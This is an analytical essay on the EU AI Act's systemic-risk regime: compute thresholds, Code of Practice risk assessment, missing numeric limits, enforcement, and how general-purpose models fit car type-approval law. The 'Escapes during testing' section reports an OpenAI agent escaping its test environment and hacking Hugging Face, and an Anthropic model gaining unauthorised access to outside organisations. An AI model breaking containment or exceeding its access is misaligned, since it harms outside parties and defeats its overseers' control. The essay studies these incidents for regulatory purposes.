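The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public yet, so outsiders depend on estimates. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, counting variants of the same model as one, and could not rule out another 22. The number has probably grown a lot since then. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months.

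Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers disclose too little, it infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tested the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the Act's threshold of 10^25, although the model's training took 7.9 × 10^24.

Developers know their own training compute much better than outsiders do, but the Commission has to be able to check their figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which three civil society organisations complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The organisations want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about compute.

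### Plans to change the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve local companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission included a review of the threshold in its priorities for 2026, but by April it had not committed to a change. The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026.

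Epoch AI's table has numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of the 33 models. With a threshold of 10^26, the figure in the Council presidency's draft of November 2023, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would remain, and the estimate for Claude is speculative. Both models from the French company Mistral would drop out.

A one-off increase in the threshold would also become outdated. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews, with continuing assessment by authorities and experts. This seems better than waiting until almost every important new model is above the threshold, although developers would be less sure which rules will apply to a model they are planning.

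### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that training compute is currently the most suitable way to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Benchmarks require a model to test, and a developer might train for the test or choose favourable conditions.

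Some developers may also prefer compute to the alternatives. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect indicator "for now". It argues that the amount of data is a worse indicator because data quality matters more, and that the law can't rely fully on benchmarks because models master them too quickly. It also asks for an optional test based on capabilities.

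### The case against it

Recital 111, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Critics doubt that training compute is still a strong predictor. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) says that greater efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) undermine the compute threshold.

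Better methods and data let a developer achieve the same performance with less compute. Llama 3 70B may already illustrate this. Epoch AI estimated its training compute from its benchmark scores at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the true figure. The method is imprecise, so this is weak evidence about one model. But if the estimate roughly reflects the model's performance, Llama 3 70B performed like models trained above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though its own training compute was below it.

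Reinforcement learning is a smaller problem for the Act than it may seem. The simple formula does not capture it well, because the model may make many attempts for each useful one. But the Commission's general rule covers compute that improves the model, so the attempts should count, as discarded synthetic data do. The remaining difficulty is that an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one used to train on text.

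Compute used at run time is harder to deal with. A "reasoning" model can work through a problem for minutes before it answers, and none of that work counts towards the threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It does not try to infer the training compute of reasoning models from their scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold.

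*The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI developer Cohere, points out that compute is not the same as capability and that risk also depends on other factors. OpenAI's video generator Sora is probably above the compute threshold, while Epoch AI found no biology models above it. Yet a specialised model that helps design a dangerous virus could do more damage than a video generator. Annex XIII mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input and output, so the legislators evidently had such models in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that handles only genetic sequences would probably be too narrow to qualify.

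Defenders of the threshold can reply that it is only a first filter, since providers can contest the result and the Commission can add models below it. This reply is fairly convincing for models that the threshold catches unnecessarily, because their developers have the evidence and a strong interest in presenting it, though DLA Piper warns that it can be difficult to prove a model has no unexpected abilities. The reply is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold. Their developers do not have to report them, so the Commission or the scientific panel must find them first, which gets harder as capable models come to need less compute.

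### Purpose and computation

The shuttle's software is high-risk because it drives a vehicle, however much compute its maker used to train it. The language model is instead classified by its training compute, whether customers use it to write birthday poems or sort job applications. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, contrasts the Act's original, context-specific approach to systems with the "unidimensional" thresholds for models, and considers this a significant shift.

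The European Parliament summarises the Act as regulating systems by risk and models by capability. That describes the intention fairly, but the Act's tests are cruder. The test under Article 6(1) is whether a failure of the shuttle's software would endanger people, regardless of how often it fails or how many people it would hurt. A slow campus shuttle is therefore in the same class as a driverless truck on a motorway. The compute threshold is even less closely tied to risk, since a model can exceed it even if no one has identified a way it could cause harm.

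Neither company can leave its class by making its product safer. The shuttle's maker could do so only by changing what the product is, for instance by selling a system that only advises a human driver about the timetable. The model's developer can avoid its class more easily, at least until the Commission designates the model, by planning a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations and spending the money it saves on better data or longer reasoning at run time.

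## Duties to mitigate systemic risk without a numeric limit

A developer whose model has systemic risk under the AI Act has four duties under Article 55, on top of the duties of every model provider. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces them from the consolidated text of July 2026. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
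- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level" that may stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

None of these duties specifies how much risk is acceptable. Halving a risk counts as mitigation, but so does reducing it by a tenth. Article 9, on high-risk systems, requires that the remaining risk be "judged acceptable", but Article 55 does not include that phrase.

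The words "state of the art" set a standard for how well a developer looks for risks, not for how much risk it may leave in place. Suppose a developer runs excellent tests, finds that its model gives real help with making nerve agents, and adds a weak filter. The Commission would surely object, but it would have to argue from the Act's general purpose that the filter was not enough.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

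*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains most of the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the three working groups behind that chapter.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code, and the European Commission says that most relevant providers have signed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

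A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all four duties. Under Article 55(2), it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Signatories can rely on the Code, but according to the Code's own objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and the European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. So no provider has a safe harbour. A provider that refuses to sign has probably gained little, since the Commission is likely to compare its methods with the Code anyway.

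### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory first writes a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

Before release, the company must go through a full assessment. It starts by identifying the risks. Under the European Commission's Code, four are compulsory for every model:

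- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks from its model, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. In the final text, non-discrimination is only one of the subjects a company must consider when it compiles its own list. A company could therefore conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, but it cannot conclude this about biological weapons.

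Next, the company analyses each risk. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside information such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests the model. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. The company uses all this to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

The Code allows the estimate to be expressed in words or numbers. It can be a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact, or a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. One company could therefore describe a risk as "moderate" and another could describe the same risk as "a 1–3% chance of €10 billion in damage", and both would have followed the Code.

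The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must act before proceeding. It can restrict access to the model, train it to refuse certain requests, filter its output or withdraw it from the market. Then it repeats the whole assessment. These rules cover the development and use of a model as well as its release, so in principle an unacceptable result can stop a training run.

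### Who decides what is acceptable

Each company sets its own acceptance criteria. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code, signatories must "describe and justify" how they will decide whether risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, they must define "systemic risk tiers", or levels of danger. The tiers must be "measurable" and defined in terms of what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Including risk estimates in the definitions is optional.

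The criteria must also include a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, users can get around safeguards, and a model can become more capable after the assessment. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size.

This requirement is partly circular, because a company has to justify how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable, but "acceptable" is defined only as meeting those criteria. The AI Office can reject a poor justification, but it would have to explain what was wrong without an external standard to cite.

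None of the three earlier drafts set a common numeric limit on harm either, so the companies had no such limit to negotiate away. The experts did use numbers for security. A company must protect its model against at least a group of outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Someone can check a security plan against that description, but no comparable standard defines how many deaths, or what probability of them, would be too much.

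### Biological weapons as an example

Under the Code, biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to make biological weapons. Each company has to define a measurable risk tier based on this phrase.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels for biological and chemical risks, High and, above it, Critical. A model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.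 Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

These definitions are fairly concrete about who gets the help, what the person is trying to make, and what the comparison is, but they do not establish how much help is "meaningful". Suppose four of 100 novices succeed at a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon, and nine of another 100 succeed with the model's help. The success rate has more than doubled, but 91 of the assisted novices still failed, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. One reasonable evaluator could call this meaningful assistance, while another could wait for a larger trial.

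Safeguards are even harder to judge. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, a determined person may only need to rephrase the question a few hundred times to get past it. Whether the filter "sufficiently" reduces the risk depends on how many such people there are, whether the company notices and bans them, and how much the answers would help them in a real laboratory. The framework does not specify what probability of an attack OpenAI would accept.

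OpenAI had to make this judgement in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It treated the product as High although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was a cautious reading of a vague threshold. A company under more commercial pressure could have decided on the same evidence not to treat the product as High, and it would be difficult to show that it had broken the rule.

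### Comparison with an earlier model

The European Commission's Code also contains a relative test, under which a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have come out before the Code or have passed a full assessment.

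Vehicle law also relies on a comparison, with manually driven vehicles, but people have driven buses for a century, which has produced accident statistics. An older language model may be "safe" only in the sense that nobody has yet linked it to a disaster.

Among other exemptions, the company need not give outside evaluators free access to a similarly safe model after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. This makes sense for a small update, since repeating every test would waste effort. But the Code lets companies disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and these increases can add up. If a company releases five models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last, each might pass when compared with its predecessor, although the fifth would fail when compared with the first. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting that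 companies use the oldest reference model, but the Code does not require them to.

### What the AI Office learns, and when

The company justifies its decision in a Model Report. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards and include its test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A model may score badly on a virology test because it refused to answer, and a reader can see this from the samples but not from the score.

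The AI Office gets the report by the time the company releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it submits a shorter one immediately. The report does not need the AI Office's approval, so a company could submit it and release the model on the same day. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

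The Code also gives the words "without undue delay" in Article 55 a fairly precise meaning. These are the deadlines for an initial report, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model | 5 days |
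| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed indirectly. This may be the hard part of the duty for a company with a language model. If a hacker shuts down a power station, the company may learn only months later that the hacker used its model to write the code. The two-day reporting deadline runs from when the company learns this.

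### The case for a numeric limit

Supporters of a numeric limit can point to older industries. Guidance for certifying large aircraft sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Vehicle law has an indicative fatality rate. In all three fields, engineers can state the target, and outsiders can argue that it is too lenient or that a design misses it.

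Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds (*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, 2024). A capability threshold specifies what a model may be able to do, such as guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, while a risk threshold specifies harm, such as a maximum increase in the probability that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. People care about capabilities only because of the harm they could cause, so it seems natural to start with the harm. Anderljung later became a vice-chair of one of the working groups that wrote the Code.

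A number would also let the public compare companies, which can currently write that their risks are "acceptable" without giving one. For example, if one developer accepted a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and another accepted one in 100,000, the public could see that the first accepted a hundred times more risk.

Who sets the criteria also matters, because the people who would die in an attack are mostly not the company's customers and have no say in the criteria it chooses. Carey criticises the Act for leaving key decisions about the content of systemic risk to private actors. He does not propose a numeric limit, but his criticism supports having a public authority set the criteria. Koessler et al. also regard regulators as ultimately the most appropriate actors to define risk thresholds.

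### The case against it

The same three authors recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because risk is much harder to estimate reliably than capabilities. They would use risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

The main difficulty is the lack of a record. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote that nuclear power had not yet had time to "express" its dangers, and Carey, who quotes him, thinks the same may be true of AI. Suppose the law capped the yearly probability that a model contributes to an attack with more than 1,000 deaths at one in 10,000. By the method used for the shuttle's death rate, showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a model met this cap would take 30,000 years of operating it without such an attack. Aircraft engineers can't observe such rare events directly either, but they can calculate the risk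 from how often parts such as pumps and sensors fail, and a language model has no comparable parts. Its dangers also depend on people who look for weaknesses and adapt, and the usual nuclear calculations leave out sabotage for similar reasons.

An estimate would instead have to multiply five uncertain guesses: the number of people who want to commit such an attack, the share who would use the model, the share who would get past its safeguards, how much its help would improve their chances, and the probability that the attack would kill as many as they hoped. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about twelve. With a best estimate of one in 10,000, the true probability could then be anywhere between roughly one in 900 and one in 120,000. If the errors all pointed in the same direction,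 the factor would be 243.

If the legal limit were one in 10,000, a company would have a strong incentive to choose assumptions that produce an estimate of one in 20,000, and the authority could hardly prove them wrong. The estimate might then look like a measurement when it is a guess. For some risks, it is also unclear what unit to use. Carey notes that threats to democracy and fundamental rights are more abstract and diffuse than threats to life, and nobody knows how to express a manipulated election as a rate per year.

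The objection about false precision is weaker than it looks, because describing a risk in words does not remove the uncertainty. An evaluator who calls a risk "moderate" has made the same five guesses without writing them down, so others cannot criticise them. The objection about gaming is stronger, but it applies to a binding limit, not to a duty to publish an estimate with its range and assumptions. The Code allows companies to give such estimates to the AI Office, and requiring them seems sensible, at least for biological and cyber risks. After a few years, the authority would know whether different companies' estimates agree well enough for a limit to be meaningful.

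### An estimate from 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute attempted such an estimate in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models matched a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. With models at that level, the estimate was 0.4% if proprietary models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

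On these figures, capable models without the extra measures would add 1.2 percentage points to the annual probability of such an epidemic. Since each one kills at least 100,000 people, this means an average of at least 1,200 additional deaths a year worldwide. The measures would remove most of the increase. This estimate is useful even if it is off by a factor of five, because it shows which precautions matter most, though one of the precautions, DNA screening, is outside a model developer's control.

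But the study also gives reason to doubt such figures. Most of the experts expected models to reach the specified level only after 2030. In a follow-up test, OpenAI's o3 had apparently reached it by April 2025, before the study came out. Experts who misjudge the timing of a capability by five years may also misjudge its consequences.

It would also be hard to turn the figure into a limit for one company. The 1.5% refers to a world with such models, not to any particular model. If legislators allowed a total additional risk of 0.1% a year and divided it equally among 30 models, each could add about 0.003%. A new developer would reduce everyone's share. Each developer could also argue that its own model adds no risk, because an attacker would otherwise use a competitor's. Aviation avoids this problem because an aircraft's risk of crashing doesn't depend on which other aircraft are on the market.

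### The Commission's powers since August 2026

According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk; in serious cases, it can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

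Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A recall could cost such a company far more, but it works only for models that run on the company's own computers, because nobody can retrieve every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

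The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool. In these talks, which began in 2025, a company explains its practices and the AI Office suggests improvements. The Office may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

Without a numeric limit, some breaches will be much easier to prove than others. The AI Office needs little more than a company's own documents to show that it released a model that exceeds its own risk criterion, or reported a cyberattack after five weeks instead of five days. But if a company faithfully follows a framework that allows too much risk, the AI Office has to show that the framework's criterion falls short of Article 55. A company with strict criteria might therefore be easier to catch than one with lax criteria, because it has promised more. The AI Office should take this into account, or it will encourage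 companies to promise as little as possible.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers for the first time on 24 August 2026, when it sent model providers requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He found the supervision before August very cooperative.

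Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of released models. She did not name the recipients. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and a company that does not answer that one can be fined.

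Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

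In November the Commission asked for more information, according to Uuk, about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The organisations behind the open letter on verifying providers' claims want the Commission to use its other powers, including evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market.

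The EU had not opened formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic by early December, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they could open that month. Some earlier headlines said the EU was already "investigating" the two companies, apparently referring to the requests for information. There is no public record so far of a fine, an ordered evaluation or a recall under these powers.

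### Escapes during testing

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the disputed question of whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin conclude that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

Article 55 suggests that the exemption does not cover everything before release, since it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models. That phrase would mean little if all earlier work were exempt. One can reconcile the two provisions by asking whether the company was testing a model already on the market. If so, the exemption does not apply, because it covers only activity before that point. If the model was unreleased, the company has a much better argument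 for exemption, although Recital 97, on the internal use of models with systemic risk, weakens it.

The Code's signatories have committed to assess risks during development and to report cyberattacks by their models. Loss of control is one of the four risks they must assess. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope, so it does not settle whether the Act exempts unreleased models. Even if a court accepted that exemption, the AI Office could still ask what an unreleased model's escape revealed about the company's security for the models it sells.

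The lack of a numeric limit would probably matter little in these cases. One can conclude that a test environment should have contained the agent without knowing the acceptable yearly rate of break-ins. The AI Office can ask whether the company took adequate precautions, noticed the escape and reported it in time. A limit would matter more if nothing had gone wrong yet and the AI Office wanted to stop a company from releasing a model that the company considered safe enough.

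## When a general-purpose model is built into a car

A car can contain AI covered by type-approval law and AI covered by the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Carmakers already run voice assistants on large language models, and developers of driverless cars have begun to use similar models to interpret traffic. Article 2(2) leaves high-risk AI systems in vehicles to type-approval law, but it does not mention models. A company that supplies a general-purpose model therefore keeps its duties under Chapter V, even if all its customers build cars.

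The other rules depend on the product:

| Product | Model | AI system | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant on a general-purpose model | Chapter V | The Act's transparency duties | Type-approval |
| Driving system based on a general-purpose model | Chapter V for the original model, unclear for the driving version | High-risk, but governed by vehicle law | Type-approval |
| Driving system with a model trained only to drive | Probably outside Chapter V | High-risk, but governed by vehicle law | Type-approval |

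### A voice assistant

Mercedes-Benz announced in January 2025 that the assistant in its new CLA would use Google's Gemini models. For example, a driver can ask for a restaurant on the route and then ask about its menu. Google has the duties of a model provider. These include the duties on systemic risk if training the version in the car took more than 10^25 operations. Mercedes-Benz, which sells the assistant under its own name, must ensure that drivers know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The car needs type-approval with or without the assistant.

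If the assistant can also operate parts of the car, it may become a safety component, because its failure could endanger people. Suppose a driver asks for less light in the cabin at night and the assistant switches off the headlights. The carmaker can prevent this with a simple conventional program that rejects such commands while the car is moving. Taylor Wessing expects convenience features to stay out of the high-risk class, but warns that vehicle law may cover functions that look harmless.

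On the literal reading of Article 2(2), the Act's transparency duties would stop applying to an assistant that became high-risk. The more dangerous assistant would then be subject to fewer direct duties than the harmless one, at least until vehicle law added its own.

### A driving system based on a general-purpose model

In December 2025, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, said it had used Gemini to train one component of its driving software. The component interprets unusual scenes in camera images, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Waymo also uses its large models to train smaller ones that run in the car.

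If Waymo offered this service in the EU, its driving system would be high-risk AI and would need approval under vehicle law. Google would keep its Chapter V duties for Gemini, but it is less clear who would have such duties for the version trained on driving data. Under the Commission's indicative threshold, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training on driving data is unlikely to have used that much. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a modified model below that threshold. Google would have to document Gemini, but perhaps nobody would have a duty under the AI Act to document how the driving data had changed it. Since both companies belong to Alphabet, the Commission might treat them as one provider,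 which would close this gap.

Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, has about ten billion parameters. It takes in video and produces a planned path and a written explanation of it. Nvidia built it on a more general model that answers questions about images and video. By the usual formula, training a model of this size on more than about 1.7 trillion tokens takes over 10^23 operations. Alpamayo 1 also generates text, so it could meet the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. It would need 167 trillion training tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold.

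Meeting the criterion is not enough, because the model must also be able to do many different tasks. The sensible test would be to ask a model retrained for driving to translate a recipe or summarise a contract. If it still does these things well, its maker can hardly argue that it only drives. If the retraining has destroyed those abilities, Chapter V probably does not cover the new version, though it still covers the original.

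A carmaker can also become the provider of a model it did not train. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), this happens when the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU and another company builds the model into a system it sells there. A carmaker in this position would have to write the model's documentation itself and might also have to assess the model's systemic risks, so it should check the licence for such an exclusion before building the model into a car.

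### A large model that can only drive

Waymo reported in 2025 that it had trained models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how traffic will move and to plan a path through it. As with language models, performance improved predictably with more compute. Developers therefore have a reason to build much larger models of this kind.

A company might use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that outputs only a path and a speed. That is twice the threshold for systemic risk, but the threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's examples of models too narrow to count as general-purpose do not include driving models, but a model that can only drive seems as narrow as one that can only play chess.

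Reading signs, predicting what a child will do and merging into traffic are different tasks, but they are all parts of driving, just as evaluating positions and planning attacks are parts of playing chess. The case for calling a model general would be stronger if it drove cars, sorted parcels and loaded dishwashers. The Act does not specify how many such skills add up to "significant generality", and the Commission's criterion is little help with a model that produces movements, because it is based on whether a model can output text, speech, images or video.

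On the better reading, the company does not have to notify the AI Office or give it a risk assessment. This seems defensible, because the main danger is a crash and the approval authority examines the whole driving system. But a carmaker may then get less information about a model that only drives than about one that can also generate text.

### What the carmaker can demand from the model provider

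*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. Under Article 53(1)(b), the documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to comply with their own obligations under the Act.

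The carmaker benefits mainly from the first purpose, because it has almost no obligations under the Act for its driving system and the article does not mention obligations under vehicle law. A model provider could therefore refuse to supply a test result that the carmaker needs for type-approval, unless the result is also necessary for a good understanding of the model. The provider can also invoke trade secrets.

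The minimum documentation set out in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence, acceptable use policy, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not expressly require error rates, known failures or response times.

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's text of *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added AI models by name to the list of supplies this duty covers and, according to the European Union's published text, made breaches punishable by fines.

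This duty appears not to apply to vehicles, because Article 25 is missing from the list of applicable provisions in Article 2(2). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* shows the list in both the 2024 and the amended wording. The agreement is meant to help the system's provider comply with the Act, and a carmaker has hardly any duties under the Act. This weighs against the argument that Article 25(4) still binds the model provider, whose duties Article 2(2) does not limit. Even if the duty applied, the agreement would have very little to cover.

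The gap is widest for free and open-source models, whose providers do not have to supply the documentation under Article 53(1)(b) unless the model has systemic risk. For a lift or a medical device, Article 25(4) would partly make up for this from August 2028, because its own open-source exemption does not extend to general-purpose models. A carmaker can rely on neither provision. It can examine the model's published parameters and test the model, but it may have no legal right to ask the developer what went wrong in training.

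If a provider withholds documentation that Article 53 requires, the carmaker can complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July. SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* reproduces the definition of a downstream provider as any provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, so the maker of a driving system should qualify. The channel is not anonymous, which may discourage a carmaker that depends on the model's provider.

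### What the vehicle authority needs to see

An approval authority wants to know whether the shuttle stops for a cyclist in low sun, how often it fails to, what happens when the model responds too slowly, and whether the vehicle's behaviour changes after an update. The number of parameters does little to answer these questions. The carmaker can answer many of them with its own simulations and track tests, but it has more difficulty finding out from outside why the model fails, or whether the training data contained the scenes it uses for testing.

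Some of the missing information exists, because Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, unless the open-source exemption applies. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office and "national competent authorities" on request, but does not have to give it to the carmaker. A vehicle approval authority is not automatically a national competent authority under the Act, and Article 60a, on road tests, mentions the two separately. A Member State could perhaps appoint the same body to both roles, since the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* confirms that states may choose one or several authorities to supervise AI systems.

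In the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, a market surveillance authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about a model can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This procedure would suit vehicles well, but Article 75 is not on the list in Article 2(2) either.

The carmaker therefore has to obtain the information by contract. It has a good argument in the negotiations, because vehicle law requires convincing evidence for approval, and without approval the supplier will lose the sale. A large carmaker may succeed with this argument, but a small shuttle company may have to accept a technology company's standard terms.

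The carmaker may not have a contract with the company that trained the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes chains in which a cloud company hosts another company's model, or in which several AI agents each use a different model. The agents' interaction can produce behaviour that no single supplier has tested. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may stop serving developers of high-risk systems if the duties to share information seem excessive or uncertain. This concern is fair, although the project behind his paper received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells access to such models. For cars, the greater danger seems to be that the supplier shares too little information.

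### Who supervises the model, the assistant and the driving system

The Commission has exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V (SpringLex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*), and it acts through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been exclusively responsible for many AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. Article 75(1) makes an exception for systems "related to products" covered by the laws in Annex I, which include the vehicle laws.

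This exception changes little for Waymo's driving system, because Article 2(2) already removes the system from the Act's supervision. The AI Office might otherwise seem responsible for it, since Waymo and Google belong to the same group. The vehicle authority would supervise the driving system, and the AI Office would supervise Gemini.

The exception matters more for voice assistants. Google announced in 2025 that it would bring Gemini to cars that use its built-in software. If Google provides both the model and the assistant, the AI Office is responsible for the assistant when it runs on a phone. In a car, the same assistant is arguably "related to" a vehicle, in which case a national market surveillance authority would have to check whether it meets the transparency duties.

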